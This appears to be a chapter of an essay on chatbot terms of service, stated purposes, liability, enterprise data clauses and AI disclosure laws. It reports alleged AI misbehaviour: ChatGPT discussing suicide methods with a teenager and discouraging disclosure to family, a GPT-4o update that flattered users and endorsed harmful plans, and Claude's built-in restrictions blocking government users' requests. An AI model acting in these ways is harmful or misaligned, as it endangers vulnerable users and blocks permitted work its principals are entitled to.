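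Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six chatbots as an EU consumer would, using copies from 6 November 2025. They chose Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot from the established companies, ChatGPT and Claude from the prominent newcomers, and Le Chat and DeepSeek from outside the United States. They included a linked document only if the terms made it part of the contract, which left 21 documents, from one for Le Chat to seven for ChatGPT. They had to use a search engine to find Copilot's terms because the link in the product led to a marketing page.

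Two people read each set of terms separately and answered 59 questions, mostly by choosing from fixed lists. The questions included whether the company described specific features and whether it gave any measure of quality. The two readers differed on 86 answers, about a quarter of the total. In 57 cases only one reader had reported a relevant passage, and in the other 29 they had reported different things. A team member with experience of legal terms then went back through the documents with each pair until they agreed. These readers knew what they were looking for, so an ordinary customer would probably miss much more.

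In their contracts, none of the six companies described the service's features, gave a figure for accuracy, speed or availability, or named the tasks the chatbot was designed for. All six listed prohibited content, disclaimed responsibility for the quality of the service, and made users liable for the chatbot's answers as well as their own prompts. They promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but kept the right to change the service itself without notice.

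Pandit and colleagues object most strongly to the rule on liability, and I think with good reason.

 

A user decides what to type, but the company trains the model, adds hidden instructions to every prompt and runs the content filters. If an answer breaks the rules, the user can only reword the request. She can also lose her account over it, and none of the companies explained which violations lead to a suspension and which to a permanent ban. But companies can't control whether someone publishes a false answer or acts on it. That would justify making users responsible for what they do with an answer, which is narrower than making them responsible for the answer itself.

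Pandit and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with other software, and they acknowledge that such disclaimers are probably widespread. They also left out advertising, help pages and the product's own screens, where companies are more likely to explain what a chatbot can do. On quality, they looked for measurable promises, so OpenAI's promise to European consumers to use "reasonable skill and care" would not have counted. Several of the companies have since revised their documents, although the researchers' preliminary check suggests that the main problems remain.

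### Why a list of bans does not state a purpose

Suppose the user with the tax letter wants to ask a chatbot whether she should appeal. She checks the usage policy and finds bans on fraud, malware and harassment, but nothing that forbids her question. She still doesn't know whether the chatbot is any good at tax appeals. The uses a policy permits include things the chatbot does well, things it does badly and many that nobody has tested.

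A stated purpose also helps both sides tell when a product has failed. A kettle that doesn't boil water is broken, and the buyer can return it. If a company never commits to a purpose for its chatbot, a customer will struggle to show that a bad answer breached the contract.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (the developer), including the specific context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose can come from the developer's instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements. A company therefore can't limit the purpose in its small print while advertising the system for something else. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that a developer could expect from ordinary human behaviour.

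Medical regulators ask for much more precision. In the United States, a device's indications for use name the condition it detects or treats and the patients it is meant for. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The table compares IDx-DR's indications with the six chatbot contracts and an invented statement about tax letters, which is based on the invented test result from the discussion of model cards.

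| | IDx-DR | The six chatbot contracts | Invented statement for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Not stated | Explaining what a tax letter asks for and by when |
| People it is for | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Not stated | People with letters about federal income tax |
| Conditions | Health care staff use it with one named camera | Not stated | The user uploads the whole letter |
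| Ruled out | Pregnant patients, among others | Prohibited content and conduct | Deciding whether to appeal |
| Failures | Missed about 13% of patients with the disease in the FDA's main evidence | Not stated | 30 wrong answers to 1,000 questions |

Doctors may still use a device outside its indications. The indications limit what the manufacturer can claim and show the doctor when she is going beyond the evidence. A chatbot user gets no such signal when she moves from asking what a letter means to asking whether to appeal.

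### Products that can do almost anything

A developer could reply that its product is more like a pen than a retina scanner, and nobody expects a pen's manufacturer to list what people may write with it. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument. The AI Act recognises general-purpose systems, and a business that uses one for a high-risk purpose, such as credit scoring, can take on the developer's legal duties for it. Pandit and colleagues point out that dividing the duties this way requires clarity about which uses the developer advertised.

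Unlike a pen manufacturer, OpenAI makes a product that answers questions, and it knows a good deal about what people ask. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), co-written by OpenAI economists, sorted a large sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing. Those categories are too broad to serve as purposes, but the company could break them down into specific tasks.

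A stated purpose is useful only if the company means it. In 2023 Microsoft's terms for its Bing chatbot, later renamed Copilot, described the service as "for entertainment purposes" and told users not to rely on it for advice, while Microsoft promoted the same product as a "copilot for the web". The terms were arguably specific, but hardly anyone who used Bing to research a mortgage would have recognised the product they described.

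### Advertised uses

OpenAI has a similar gap between its publicity and its rules. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives "navigating complex healthcare systems" as an example of what people do with ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users. The October 2025 version of its usage policy banned tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The two are compatible, since explaining a hospital bill is not medical advice, but a person who gets help with the bill may well go on to ask whether her chest pain is serious. If the chatbot answers, she has little reason to think she has broken a rule.

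Some users blame such answers for injuries. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a man alleges ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. The states' main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", object to the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, and cite harms that include poor tax advice. The allegations are unproven, but such claims of reliability would conflict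 with OpenAI's contract, under which American users rely on its output at their "sole risk". American consumer law generally doesn't let small print cure a misleading advertisement, so if the states prove the claims were misleading, the disclaimer may not help OpenAI much.

### Terms as a defence

Disclaimers have already helped OpenAI in one case. In 2023 ChatGPT wrongly summarized a lawsuit for a journalist as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its terms and on-screen warnings made clear that answers could be wrong, and a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact. The journalist had checked the claim and never published it. The warnings mattered as evidence of how a well-informed reader understood one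 answer, and the judge had other reasons, including the lack of any proven harm to Walters.

OpenAI relied on its terms far more heavily in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the chatbot became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were. It also alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

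In its court reply of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the teenager's death. It argued that if anything could count as a cause, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had contributed, as quoted by Futurism. NBC News reported that OpenAI cited terms that bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, ban its use for suicide or self-harm, and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

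The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025), referring to OpenAI's published instructions for its models. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI had therefore given its model fairly detailed instructions for handling a use that it banned in its rules for users.

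A clause that forbids using ChatGPT for self-harm is fairly good evidence that OpenAI expected some people to do so. That makes it difficult to defend calling such use unforeseeable. In California, a manufacturer that blames misuse generally has to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. The clause doesn't prove the family's case, though. A company can ban people from using a chatbot to plan a suicide and still want it to respond kindly if they try, because a flat refusal might leave someone in distress feeling more alone.

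OpenAI's arguments about the cause of Adam's death are stronger. If a jury accepted that his illness would have led to his death anyway, OpenAI could win without showing that he had agreed to its terms.

No jury has considered the case yet. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the Raines' suit. By 1 December there were 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and OpenAI's liability was still undecided.

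### What a ban shows when the user is a child or in crisis

A ban in a contract shows that the company refused permission for something and, if the user read it, that she knew this. It doesn't show that she knew what the product might do to her, which a court or an ethicist would want to know before deciding that she had accepted a risk. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm contains no warning that someone might come to depend on the product, or that its safeguards might fail.

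After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged a more useful fact, that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A parent deciding whether to let a 16-year-old use it for hours a day would surely have wanted to know that. The Raines argue in their complaint that adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor their son Adam's use. That depends on where the warnings would have appeared, because parents are unlikely to read the terms of an account that their child opened alone.

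The terms may also not bind children. Under California law, people under 18 can make many contracts but can usually cancel them. A parent who sued OpenAI on behalf of two Hawaii children in October 2026 goes further and alleges that its terms are void for minors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that children "need only give their names, say they are at least 13" and click "Continue". One of the two children is 12. The suit concerns data, but the argument would also matter in injury cases, because OpenAI can't easily hold a child to the rules in an agreement the child can cancel.

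OpenAI could still argue that its rules work like a medicine label, which shows what the manufacturer intended whether or not the buyer agreed to anything. That argument is stronger than one based on contract. But people judge a label by whether it reaches the person at risk in time and explains the danger, and a clause in a usage policy does both poorly.

Most of the people who died in the early cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' summary of eight of the lawsuits, five of them over deaths. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The law treats nearly all adults as able to make a contract, even in distress, so the three adults could not have escaped the terms as easily as a child could.

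The timing of their consent is a greater problem. Adam Raine started with geometry and chemistry homework and, according to the complaint, confided his suicidal thoughts only months later. A person who signs up for help with essays accepts the terms with essays in mind. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human, that it can't provide the support the person needs and that she should contact someone she trusts or a crisis line. That message would reach her when it mattered, but OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times suggests that repeating such a message is not always enough.

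The terms are even less relevant to people who never used the chatbot. In one of the coordinated cases, First County Bank sued on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. She had not accepted any terms, so OpenAI can't argue that she broke them or agreed to bear the risk.

### When the product changes after the agreement

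The Raines' complaint also alleges that on 12 February 2025, when Adam was already a user, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of content the model must refuse, and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. His family blames the change, although his worsening state could also explain the rise. He had signed up for a product with different rules, and a user would have had to follow OpenAI's technical documents to learn of the change.

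On 25 April 2025, two weeks after his death, OpenAI updated the same model, GPT-4o, in a way that many users did notice. The update made it flatter people and agree with them, even when they described harmful plans or strange beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Its automated tests and user trials had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

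OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It then promised to announce even subtle changes in future. That August, however, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for ChatGPT users with little warning, and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after they complained. Some had built working habits around the old model, and others had grown attached to it. The terms gave them no right to keep it.

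Customers also complain about getting less than they paid for. In June 2026, two users of the AI search company Perplexity filed a proposed class action. They claim that it draws people into fixed-term subscriptions and then "dramatically" cuts their services partway through, without notice, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. Their claim should be fairly simple if the contract promised a particular number of searches. If it promised only access to "the service", Perplexity could argue that they still have it.

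European law limits such changes. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term may be unfair if it lets a company alter its product "unilaterally without a valid reason". Pandit and colleagues argue that the chatbot companies' right to change the service without notice may be unfair on this ground, depending on the reasons the companies give. A 2019 directive on digital services normally requires a company that makes a continuing service noticeably worse to tell the customer in advance, and then gives the customer 30 days to cancel free of charge.

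To use that right, a customer has to show that the service has become worse, which is difficult if the company never wrote a specific description of it. She can appeal to what buyers reasonably expect, including from advertisements, but it would be much easier to point to a line such as "20 research reports a day" or "at least 95% of tax deadlines read correctly". Specific terms therefore protect people after they agree as well as before.

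Users would quickly tire of announcements about every change, since companies now replace their leading models every few months and adjust them more often. A company could send direct messages only about changes that remove something people paid for, loosen a safeguard or noticeably alter the advice they get, and list the rest in a public log. That rule would not have produced a warning about the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because OpenAI didn't know beforehand that the update mattered. People who had asked ChatGPT for advice during the few days the update was live needed to hear afterward that it might have agreed with them too readily.

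## Enterprise terms: what deployers agree to and pass on

When a hospital buys a chatbot for its staff, its lawyers can compare suppliers, ask questions and sometimes change the wording of the contract. The contract is therefore usually more specific about data than the terms a consumer clicks through. The hospital's patients never see it, so they depend on what the supplier told the hospital and how much of that the hospital passes on.

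### What a business contract adds

Business contracts usually bar the supplier, by default, from training on the customer's content. They also tend to include a data processing agreement, a list of the subcontractors who will handle the data, a right to audit the supplier, and an indemnity, which is the supplier's promise to pay if someone sues the customer over the product.

The GDPR requires much of this from suppliers with European customers. Under Article 28, a contract for handling personal data on someone else's behalf must state the purpose, the duration, the types of data and the kinds of people concerned. The supplier must follow the customer's documented instructions, get permission before bringing in subcontractors, and hold them to the same duties. The customer's rights are weaker in practice than they sound, because customers usually approve subcontractors in general terms, with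 a chance to object to new ones, and a large supplier tends to answer an audit request with a report by an auditor it hired.

The standard business terms of three developers, paraphrased here from their 2025 versions, differ most on training.

| | OpenAI's *Services Agreement* | Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* | Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No use of customers' content to develop or improve the services unless the customer explicitly agrees | No training of models on customers' content | No training or fine-tuning of any AI model without the customer's permission or instruction |
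| Wrong answers | The customer must check answers, with human review where appropriate | The customer should check factual claims independently | Answers may be inaccurate |
| Indemnity | Copyright and similar claims | Copyright and similar claims | Copyright and similar claims |
| Promised error rate | None | None | None |

OpenAI's promise is the widest. It uses "develop" and "improve" to describe what the company won't do, so the breadth of those words, which is a problem in consumer notices, protects the customer here. Anthropic's clause is shorter and easier to understand, but read literally, it leaves room for uses other than training. Google's covers every AI model, including ones the customer didn't buy, but whoever runs the customer's account can give permission, and the staff who type into the product may never hear about it.

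None of the indemnities would cover a hospital if a wrong dose in a draft note harmed a patient. Google Cloud's terms also barred customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes, but allowed administrative tasks. A hospital's lawyer would have to decide whether drafting the record of a consultation is clinical or administrative.

### Training clauses in ordinary software contracts

Many organisations get AI through software they already use, such as a records system or a video-call service, and have no contract with the AI's developer. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that clauses letting a vendor "improve", "build" or "enhance" its products can extend to training AI models unless the customer negotiates a limit. Companies wrote much of this language before generative AI existed.

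PYMNTS also cites figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, published by Stanford Law School's CodeX centre in March 2025. In 92% of AI contracts, the vendor claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needed, compared with 63% across the market. This is a poor measure of how many vendors claim the right to train on customer data, because it also includes rights such as counting how often customers press a button. It does suggest that buyers are usually wrong to assume the vendor will use their data only to run the software.

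In 2023 Zoom revised its terms to include a broad licence to use customers' content, with machine learning and AI training among the purposes. The change drew little attention for months. When customers objected in August, Zoom first promised not to train on their audio, video or chats without consent, and a few days later promised not to train on them at all. The licence was fairly specific, since it named AI training, but customers had agreed to it anyway, which suggests that many businesses don't read updates to terms.

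In May 2024, customers of Slack, the workplace messaging service, discovered that its privacy principles allowed it to analyse their messages and files to develop machine-learning models. Slack said it used the data for features such as suggesting channels and emoji, and did not train large language models on it. Only an organisation could opt out, by sending an email, so an employee who objected could not opt out herself.

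Courts may be less forgiving of a business than of a consumer. The Ninth Circuit doesn't assume that a reasonable user has the skill of an experienced business lawyer, but a hospital employs business lawyers, and a judge could well expect them to have asked what "improve" covered. The hospital's best reply would be that a 2019 clause permits only what both sides could have had in mind at the time.

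A careful buyer's contract would also cover data that no longer identifies anyone. Under American health privacy law, a vendor needs the hospital's permission to strip identifying details from patients' records, but that permission can be a single line in a long agreement. Once the vendor has properly removed those details, the law no longer limits what it does with the records. A hospital could close this gap with a clause such as "The vendor will not use recordings, transcripts or copies with the names removed to train or test any AI model, its own or another company's."

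### What a doctor can tell a patient about the note-taker

Suppose a hospital buys an AI note-taker. A developer supplies the language model that writes the notes, a software vendor builds the note-taker around it, and a doctor uses it with a patient. The vendor's phrases and the doctor's answers below are invented, but most of the questions are ones that nearly all the New York patients in the consent survey wanted answered.

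| The patient asks | Who could know | What the vendor told the hospital | What the doctor can honestly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the recording go? | The vendor | "Secure cloud partners" | "To the company that makes this, and to some others I can't name" |
| How long will they keep it? | The vendor and its subcontractors | "In line with our retention schedule" | "I don't know" |
| Will they use it to train AI? | The vendor | "To provide and improve the service" | "Possibly" |
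| How often does it get things wrong? | The vendor or the hospital, if either has tested it | "Industry-leading accuracy" | "I don't know, but I check every note" |

Even if the doctor takes her time and is completely candid, the patient will not learn where his recording goes, because the vendor never told the hospital. The developer could not answer most of these questions either, since it may not know that its model is writing medical notes. Its system card might include a health benchmark score, but that score doesn't measure how often this product makes errors in notes from this hospital's consultations.

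The hospital can still refuse to sign until the vendor answers, and it can compare a few hundred draft notes with the recordings and count the mistakes. If hospitals, like doctors, had to answer for what they should have known, not being told by the vendor would be a poor excuse for a hospital that never asked.

Even an exact disclosure can become false. OpenAI normally deleted API customers' logs after 30 days. In May 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered the company to preserve them, except for customers whose contracts ruled out keeping any logs. Until that duty ended in September, any business that had told its own customers their data was "deleted within 30 days" was misinforming them, and it could correct this only if it followed the lawsuit or heard from OpenAI.

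### Lawsuits over recordings

In California, the missing information can be as basic as the fact that a conversation is being recorded. State law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. This requirement is separate from informed consent to treatment, so it also applies to recording for note-taking.

Jose Saucedo saw a doctor at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, he learned from his medical notes that an AI app called Abridge had recorded the appointment. He sued Sharp in state court in San Diego that November and wants to represent other patients. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports a further allegation that Sharp falsely documented that patients had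 consented.

Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a technology vendor's summary, gives Saucedo's account of contacting the clinic. He says Sharp apologised and acknowledged the recording, but told him that the audio would stay on the recording vendor's servers for about 30 days and that nobody could remove it sooner. If so, the clinic knew at least one of the facts in the table above but told him only after he could no longer act on it. ArcaMax reports that Sharp has declined to comment on the case. The suit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so even 10,000 recordings could cost $50 million.

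In April 2026 several patients brought a similar suit in federal court in San Francisco against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which also used Abridge. Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026) quotes their claim that they "did not receive clear notice" that an AI platform would record them. The allegations in both suits are unproven. Two of Sharp's local competitors, UC San Diego Health and Kaiser, require consent, according to iHeart's *A.I. In The Exam Room?* (2026), so asking patients is possible.

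A vague request might not be enough in such a case. In the brief Canadian script discussed earlier, the doctor never mentions a recording, which is the most important fact under a recording law. A patient could reasonably think the software just types what the doctor dictates.

The vendor's contract can matter in these cases too. California judges disagree about when a supplier of recording software counts as an outsider listening in rather than a tool of the business that uses it. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let callers to several large companies pursue a claim over Google's call-centre software because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its AI models. On that view, a promise not to train on recordings may not protect a vendor that is still able to, and hospitals would have reason to ask what a vendor can do with recordings as well as what it promises.

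Information can also fail to reach patients when nobody has hidden it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software called CAD4TB reads chest X-rays in places without a radiologist. In a 2014 validation study, given one person with tuberculosis and one without, the software scored the first higher 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinics have this published figure, but according to Brown and Yamoah, patients aren't told that software read their X-ray or how often it errs, and they have no formal way to ask for a human reading.

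They infer this from how health services designed and documented the programmes. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about such systems, so some clinics may explain more than the documents suggest. For many of these patients, the alternative to the software is no reading at all. That is a good reason to use it but a weak reason not to mention it, since a person who knows that the software misses some cases is more likely to come back if she keeps coughing.

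### What the EU AI Act requires at each link

The AI Act is the main attempt to pass information down this chain. Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own products. The documentation must convey a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents. Article 13 requires high-risk systems, such as software that scores job applicants, to come with instructions for the organisations that use them.

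| | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Who informs whom | Model developer to the company building on the model | Maker of a high-risk system to the deployer |
| Purpose | Tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it suits | Intended purpose |
| Errors | No figure on the minimum list | Level of accuracy and how the maker measured it |
| Groups of people | Not on the minimum list | Performance for particular groups, where appropriate |
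| Dangers | Acceptable use policy | Known or foreseeable situations that could harm health, safety or rights |
| Data | Type and origin of training data | What input the system needs |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

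Article 13 is far more useful to a deployer than Annex XII. It requires the error figures that the business contracts leave out, and a hospital that received them could repeat them to patients. Annex XII requires the size of the model and the length of text it can accept, which an engineer needs, but a developer could provide every item without stating how often the model makes errors. The duty to explain limitations might require more, but the Act lets developers protect trade secrets, and developers of many open-source models are exempt from Article 53(1)(b).

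The hospital's note-taker probably falls between the two. Drafting notes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 13 would apply only if the product counted as a medical device that needs outside approval, which is more likely if it also suggests diagnoses. Otherwise, the vendor receives the developer's Annex XII documentation, but the AI Act doesn't require the vendor to give the hospital an error rate. The GDPR requires the hospital to tell patients who receives their data and why, so European patients may learn where a recording goes but very little about how well the software works.

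Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system on the Act's list helps make decisions about them. This duty covers only the fact that the system is being used. A rejected job applicant can ask for an explanation under another article, but she would have to know that she can.

### Any lawful use, or a list of forbidden ones

Business customers usually want more specific terms from AI developers. In 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded less specific ones, and Anthropic refused.

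American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days, according to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

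Anthropic based its case largely on what it knew about its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The two bans, with the reasons given for them, therefore resembled the out-of-scope uses that the original model card proposal asked developers to list.

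The department replied that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Thayer (2026) argues more calmly, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier reserving control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

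The worry about uncertainty is partly justified, because a ban on a named use still needs interpreting. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed threshold, and the two sides disagreed about whether the contract ruled out using Claude in a continuing overseas operation. It is undisputed, however, that Amodei then confirmed Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had questioned, so the parties could resolve at least one such disagreement by asking.

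"Any lawful use" has a different defect. It names no use, so what it permits depends on laws that may not cover a given use or may change. OpenAI's contract is an example. On 28 February, the day after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI published wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that let the department use its models "for all lawful purposes". The contract barred using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

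Critics called this vague (The Intercept, 2026), and within days OpenAI and the department added to the text. The new language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department accepts that this includes tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sources. This answers one of the hardest questions about what "lawful" covers. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave open what happens when the system collects Americans' data by accident, which is close to the risk Amodei described.

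OpenAI's stronger argument is that it can verify for itself that the department respects the limits, because it runs its models in the cloud with its own filters and keeps staff with security clearance involved. Anthropic's bans were more precise, but the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so they depended entirely on the department's good faith. OpenAI also maintains that its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so that later changes would not loosen it, but it is hard to find this stated plainly in the published clauses.

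On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two laws.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a proper chance to respond. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the supply chain risk label under the other law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that relying on Claude was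 a security risk, partly because restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

Neither court decided whether a developer ought to name forbidden uses. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier, and the Washington majority treated the disputed clause as a term the department was entitled to consider essential. A customer that dislikes a developer's limits can go elsewhere, but the Americans the surveillance clause was meant to protect had no part in the negotiation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on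 20 November that the court had not yet decided but would probably agree.

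## What regulators need to be told and how they can check it

A disclosure's length is a much smaller problem for a regulator, who can assign someone to read a 40,000-word system card, than for a patient who has a minute or two to decide about an AI note-taker. Regulators need statements precise enough to check and a way to check them. Laws passed since 2024 have made developers publish more, but much of it is too general for anyone to prove wrong.

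### How disclosure laws fall short

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws that make developers describe their training data. A law has a specification gap if the information it requires cannot achieve the law's purpose, such as protecting privacy. It has an enforcement gap if nobody makes sure that companies publish the information and that it is true. It has an impact gap if the information is useful and accurate but neither customers nor companies do anything differently.

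To find specification gaps, the researchers sort disclosures into levels by what the developer provides. The last column below shows how each level applies to the user who uploaded a letter from the tax office.

| Level | What the developer hands over | What it could reveal about the tax letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, types of content, whether there is personal data | The training data includes some personal information |
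| 1b: supply chain | How, when and from whom the company got the data | The company trains on files that users upload |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Whether this letter is there |
| 2b: subset access | Part of the data | Roughly how common such letters are, if the sample is random |
| 2c: full access | All the data | Whether the letter is there, and whether it still shows her name |

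On personal information, the laws that the researchers examined stop at the descriptions in levels 1a and 1b.

### Was my letter in the training data?

A user may want to know whether a company trained a model on her letter. A statement that training data "may include personal information" doesn't tell her, because it could be true whether or not the company used her letter. Shen and colleagues list membership access, the ability to check whether a specific item was in the training data, as the minimum that would answer her question, and they found no law that requires it.

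The company would have to search its training data for the letter. Software may have already removed her name and address, so a search for the exact text could miss it. Most of the wording is standard and went to thousands of other people, so a search for one of those paragraphs would find letters that aren't hers. The company would need to search for a long, distinctive passage, such as the one with her own figures, and allow for small changes.

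A person can't find out whether a chatbot was trained on her letter just by asking it to repeat the letter. If it fails, she has learned almost nothing, because models absorb much more text than anyone can make them reproduce. Even an exact copy isn't quite proof. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that models can produce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by joining fragments from elsewhere.

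She would also have to trust the company's yes or no, since only someone with access to the data could check it. A search tool open to everyone would create its own privacy problem. A former husband with a copy of the letter could use it to find out whether she had discussed her debts with a chatbot. European law comes closest to helping her, because it lets people ask a company whether it holds personal data about them. But a developer may be able to reply that it cannot identify one person in its training data.

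A regulator with access to a subset of the data can check more general claims by sampling documents at random. If one document in 10,000 is a tax letter, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters, so a regulator could test a claim about trillions of words with a sample that software can scan quickly.

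If a company gives regulators a sample of its training documents, it has to draw that sample honestly from everything it used. Researchers have some ways to test whether a model was trained on the documents a company provides. Finding documents the company left out is much harder, unless the investigator already knows what to look for.

Regulators also have reason to ask whether a model was trained on the questions in the benchmarks used to test it. Such training inflates the model's scores, which would undermine the figures in its system card. AI researchers who support California's disclosure law raised this problem in a court brief, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

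### What happened with food labels

Campaigners for AI transparency often use the nutrition label as their model, but Shen and colleagues think it is a poor one. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

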